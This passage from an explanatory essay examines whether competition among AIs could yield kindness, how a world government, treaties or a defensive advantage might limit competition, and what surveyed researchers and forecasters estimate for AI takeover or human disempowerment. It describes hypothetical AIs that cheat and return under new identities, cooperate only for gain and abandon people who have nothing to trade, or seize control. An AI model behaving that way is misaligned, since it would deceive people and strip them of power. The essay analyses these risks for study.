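Millidge thinks competition can produce something like human values only if agents have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, communicate well, and remember how others have behaved. More surprisingly, he also thinks computing power has to be limited and cheating has to be possible. A rule like "don't steal" saves people from working out whether each theft would benefit them. An AI that could calculate this perfectly every time wouldn't need the rule. And if AIs could read one another's minds, cheating might disappear, along with many of the values people developed to prevent it.

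A single AI that was stronger than all the others combined would not need to cooperate with them. If it were only stronger than each of them individually, it would still need to, because the others could form a coalition. The most promising society for cooperation would have many AIs of similar ability, made by different companies and working for different customers. They would trade constantly and could keep excellent records.

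Reputation might be harder to maintain for AIs. A shopkeeper who cheats his customers has to face them the next day, but an AI that cheats might return under another name or as a new version.

People can usually find something to trade because they want many different things at different times. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have fewer opportunities to trade with one that wanted only staplers. Two AIs might also merge into one agent that pursued both their goals, and then neither would need to be trustworthy or kind to the other.

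Even the most promising society would meet these conditions only among its AIs, because people would be much weaker than the AIs and might have little to sell them. Millidge's argument therefore gives more reason to expect AIs to treat one another decently than to expect them to be kind to people.

### Cooperating without caring

Some people expect AIs to become genuinely kind if they develop among other agents who reward cooperation. Psychopaths haven't replaced everyone else, which suggests that caring about others is not simply a handicap. This may be because people are good at noticing when someone wants a deal but doesn't care about them.

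In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares replies that our ancestors' kindness helped them to find allies, but there are other ways to do that. An AI could build up a record of honesty, let others inspect its mind, or merge with its allies. The AIs in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate only because they get more points by doing so, and the points could stand for anything an AI values, such as paperclips.

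Soares also thinks that human kindness depends on many details that could have been different, such as how long people are patient with someone who keeps letting them down, how much they adopt other people's goals, and how they avoid being exploited. A mind that differed greatly in these respects might not be nice in any sense we would recognise. Empathy may also depend on a quirk of the human brain. If people understand others using the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain could easily become painful. An AI with a different design might feel nothing similar.

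A kind AI could also revise its own values. Suppose it notices that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could become kinder to people it can't see, or decide that its kindness was a mistake and get rid of it. Soares admits that each of his examples is implausible, but he uses them to show how many things could go differently.

A supporter of shard theory, commenting on *Niceness is unnatural*, agrees that kindness won't appear by default. But the commenter argues that developers could study how our social instincts work and try to build something similar, rather than repeat human evolution and hope for the same result. An AI that already valued altruism might also protect that value when it resolved conflicts between its values. Another reader thinks "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural", since niceness is common in nature. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan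 values don't come free*, a related essay by Soares, objects that he seems to assume from the start that kindness is very unusual among possible minds.

We have too few examples of minds to know how unusual kindness is. Soares has a stronger case when he says that cooperation doesn't require kindness. The difference between the two would matter most to people who had nothing left to trade, because an AI that cooperated only for its own benefit would have no reason to keep cooperating with them.

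### Ways to limit competition

If people can't count on winning or on their rivals' kindness, they could try to restrict the competition. Bostrom has suggested a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It could forbid anyone to create locusts, or tax those who did nothing but expand and use the money to support art and play.

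In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers a world government and two other ways to prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, and most people probably wouldn't have chosen farming if they had been able to decide together.

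Countries today can keep many inefficient policies, but Assadi warns that this may not last. Technology changes so fast that competition has little time to spread the institutions that work best with each new set of inventions. If progress slowed, competition could have time to spread them.

One alternative to a world government is strong agreements between independent powers. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences. They drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves.

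States find this harder, partly because they can't easily bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the land. But the extra land would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest.

A treaty could require each country to deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Rivals might even build robots together to enforce their treaties, as long as neither could hide a trap in the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard such traps might be to rule out. Entrants wrote software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest but could help a country cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead. Some people expect advanced AIs to avoid this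 problem by showing one another their code, but Assadi points out that the inner workings of neural networks may be almost as hard to read as our brains.

The other option is to make defence so much easier than attack that communities can ignore their competitors. Assadi thinks this may have let people in the Andaman Islands remain hunter-gatherers for so long, since farmers had no ships that could reach them. Future technology might protect a whole planet or galaxy in the same way, or it might favour attackers.

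States may not always need so much protection to keep serving their citizens. MacInnes's argument is discouraging. But if Patell is right about competition between two states, citizens might be safer in a world with two large blocs than in one with many rivals, though the blocs could still have an arms race.

### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

A world government strong enough to stop harmful competition could also become a tyranny that nobody could escape. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a global totalitarian state would have no foreign rivals to copy or fall behind. Its leaders could refuse all change, which is easier than working out which changes would threaten them. Even a well-meaning world government might decay without competition, as monopolies often do.

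Carlsmith shares these fears. To prevent dangerous competitors from arising, a government might have to restrict reproduction, research and space travel. He compares such a government to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locusts. Banning only locusts would leave people much freer than banning all competition, but enforcing the ban would still mean inspecting every laboratory that might create them.

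A government could also cause lock-in, in which some values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. In 1787, John Adams, the future US president, predicted that America's new institutions would last for thousands of years and said it was therefore vital that they "begin right". The constitution drafted that year protected slavery. Later generations abolished it, but only after a civil war. A government that could prevent all unwanted change might have kept slavery for ever.

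Ending competition also wouldn't ensure that people thought carefully about what they wanted. In one online discussion, a participant guessed that people would lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to do so. Another guessed about 20 per cent, and thought competition might help prevent some of the easier mistakes. Agreements between independent powers would leave more room than a world government to experiment and correct errors, which may be why Assadi finds them more promising.

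### Could values ever escape competition?

Advanced AI might make it possible to keep the same values for a very long time. An AI needn't age, whereas human leaders die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi suggests that AIs could also keep exact records of their goals and return to an earlier version if they drifted. People who set those goals would in effect be choosing their own future.

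Others think that values may always have some effect on competitive success. An AI that insists on perfect copies of its values has to check every successor, which slows its growth. An AI that doesn't care at all about its successors' values grows faster, but its own values soon disappear. Competition may therefore favour lineages between these extremes, whose values keep changing.

In that case, a utilitarian that plans to compete now and create happy beings later could fail, because its successors might no longer want to create them by the time the competition ends. The paperclip maximiser would have the same problem. One writer who takes this view guesses that the resulting future would be, on average, about a tenth as good as one under human control, but far better than one full of paperclips.

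A singleton might not escape this process either, since its own departments could compete for money and influence. It might also meet aliens who had never restricted competition. Carlsmith isn't very worried about them, because he suspects life is too rare for us to have neighbours.

Assadi offers a way to estimate the risk of an evolutionary future, assuming that humans don't die out or lose control to AI first. If the only ways to prevent it are a world government ($G$), strong agreements ($A$) and a strong advantage for defenders ($D$), then

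$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } A \mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G \text{ or } A).$$

He doesn't recommend any particular numbers. Probabilities of 70, 50 and 40 per cent, for example, would give a minimum risk of 14 per cent. Getting the minimum below 1 per cent would require being more than 99 per cent sure that at least one of the three safeguards would exist. The risk could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might have the power to stop harmful competition but not use it. But an evolutionary future is defined only as one that almost nobody would have chosen, and if Millidge is right about what competition can produce, it might still have plenty of friendship and play in it.

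## How likely do informed people think the loss is?

Assadi leaves readers to estimate how likely the loss is. Thousands of AI researchers have given probabilities in surveys, but the questions were mostly about human extinction or humans losing power. What people value in humanity could be lost without either of these happening, and vice versa.

### Extinction, takeover and loss

The imaginary futures below show how the events come apart.

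| Future | Humans extinct | Humans alive but powerless | AI takeover | Valued features gone | Most possible value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seizes control, kills everyone and makes paperclips | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI seizes control, leaves people a pleasant Earth and turns the other planets into paperclips | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| People gradually stop having children, and conscious, playful AIs carry on | Yes | No | No | No | No |
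| People stay in charge, but competition removes leisure, affection and art | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People slowly lose all influence to AIs that are happy, kind and artistic | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of these answers are debatable. A person who cares mainly about life on Earth might be fairly content with the second future. But *quick polls on agi doom* points out that many longtermists, who care a great deal about the far future, would call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly.

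Civilisation could collapse without humans going extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that some people might survive a disaster that killed billions and destroyed every government. Humans could also die out without civilisation collapsing first.

### What AI researchers said

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

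The main question about risk was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It gave no deadline. The previous survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included the same question.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
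| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Medians can jump like this when people answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of researchers answered at least 10 per cent. If a few in every hundred had answered 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would have been lower.

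The answers also varied widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, with some giving 100. About three quarters put the chance at 1 per cent or higher, which is a lot for an event this bad, so his conclusion that the field can't agree on anything goes a little too far.

People often repeat the 10 per cent figure without its definition. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes it as roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But a researcher who answered 10 per cent might have meant a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 8 per cent chance that people survive but lose power over their future.

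Other surveys use broader definitions of the loss. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if people carried on as usual. However, the examples of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so these results are very weak evidence about whether human values will survive.

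### Forecasters and public warnings

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events, for forecasts it can later check. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI-caused disaster that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. According to the article, nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone; it probably won't, but the odds that it will are still worryingly high.

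Forecasters with good records on other subjects disagree about this one. In a tournament the institute reported on in 2023, 88 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI, and their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest. The 29 AI experts generally gave much higher estimates, most between one in a thousand and near certainty.

Sceptics and worried people agree more when the question is broader. In another of the institute's projects, from the spring of 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported wellbeing within the next thousand years. The median estimate was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the concerned group. This is closer to the question of what people could lose, though a society might report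 high wellbeing after giving up art or concern for the weak.

In the autumn of 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same autumn, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

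According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to extinction, a figure he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Both were talking about extinction, which is narrower than the event in the AI Impacts survey.

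Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has given warnings without precise numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November he was saying there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away. A coup would also differ from the events above, because people could carry it out and later generations might reverse it.

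### Putting the probabilities together

None of these figures gives the expected loss of what people value. To estimate that, we also need to know how much would be lost after a takeover and how much without one. If $p$ is the probability of an AI takeover, $a$ is the share of value lost if it happens, and $b$ is the share lost through competition or error if it doesn't, then

$$\text{expected loss}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

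Suppose Rosa and Leo choose their own inputs. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of them.

| | Chance of takeover ($p$) | Loss after takeover ($a$) | Loss without takeover ($b$) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 50% | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Leo | 10% | 50% | 60% | 59% |

Rosa and Leo reach similar totals for very different reasons. Rosa fears a takeover, while Leo thinks people will probably stay in control but waste most of the future. We can see which disagreements matter most by replacing one of each person's numbers with the other's.

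| What they borrow | Rosa's new total | Leo's new total |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 18.5% | 55% |
| Loss after takeover | 30% | 63.5% |
| Loss without takeover | 77.5% | 14% |

Rosa's total changes most when she uses Leo's estimate of the chance of a takeover. Leo's total hardly changes when he uses hers, because he thinks a takeover would be about as bad as no takeover. His total depends mostly on how badly he thinks people would do if they stayed in control.

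They would also disagree about what to do. Halving the chance of a takeover would reduce Rosa's expected loss from 52.5 to about 31 per cent, but it would raise Leo's from 59 to 59.5 per cent, because he thinks the future is a little worse without a takeover. Leo would do more good by his own standards if he worked on agreements to limit competition, or on helping people to reflect before they used their power.

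The surveys concentrate on something like $p$, the chance of a takeover. The median answer was 10 per cent, although the survey's question was broader. If we treat that figure as the chance of a takeover, the risk of one adds at most 10 percentage points to the expected loss, even if a takeover would destroy everything of value. Losses without a takeover could add up to 90 points, and there are far fewer estimates of those.

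Informed people also disagree about the other two inputs. Greenblatt would choose a higher $a$ than Barnett, because he expects unaligned AIs to create much less of what people value. MacAskill guesses that a surviving humanity would achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of the future's potential, even with partial convergence and trade, which suggests a $b$ of 90 per cent or more.

MacAskill is comparing the future with the best one that people could achieve. If Leo compared it with life today instead, he might expect a future without a takeover to be a large gain. Two people can therefore expect the same future and report very different losses. The formula also needs adjusting for futures full of suffering, which could be worse than nothing, making the share lost more than 100 per cent.

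### How much should we trust these numbers?

Small changes in wording can make a big difference to people's forecasts. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098, although both questions seem to be about when machines will be able to do all our work.

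The questions about extinction and disempowerment may be less sensitive to wording. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent for the main version and 18.2 per cent for all three versions together, so the other wordings can't have changed the average much unless their effects cancelled out. But none of the three asked people what worried them most. Portfolio describes a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

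Low response rates are a more serious problem. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suggests that researchers who weren't worried about AI may have been less likely to open the 2023 survey. If the 10 per cent who answered in 2024 gave an average of 18 per cent, and everyone else would have given 2 per cent, the overall average would be only about 4 per cent. The same reader credits the survey team with taking steps to reduce this bias.

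Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suspect a bias towards alarm. The article notes that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have made its methods seem less robust than they are. The results could also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list of researchers.

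Selection clearly affects the results from smaller groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of the question, and the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Among 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk in 2026, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent. People who choose to spend time on a danger are likely to think it is serious, although some made that choice because they had looked at the evidence.

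The individual estimates have the same problem. Irving's came from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits the sample isn't representative. People in such a small field also influence one another, so ten researchers who say 10 per cent may not have reached the figure independently.

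AI systems can't provide an independent opinion either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an estimate that matches the human median in 2024, but the models may just be repeating articles about these surveys.

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction from AI, but some shorter-term forecasts about AI can soon be checked for accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public predicted how long a software task AI will be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Each group's median was between three and four hours. But people who are good at predicting the next few months of progress may still be bad at predicting what superintelligent AI would do.

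Survival wouldn't tell us much about whose forecast was right, and after extinction nobody would be left to compare them. Suppose one person gives a 1 per cent chance of extinction in the next decade and another gives 10 per cent. Their probabilities of survival are 99 and 90 per cent, so survival would favour the first person's forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

Even an accurate forecaster may be answering a different question from the one we care about. A reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Two people might both put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, one because she thinks AI is fairly safe and the other because he expects governments to step in. If it became clear that governments would do nothing, only he would have to raise his estimate.
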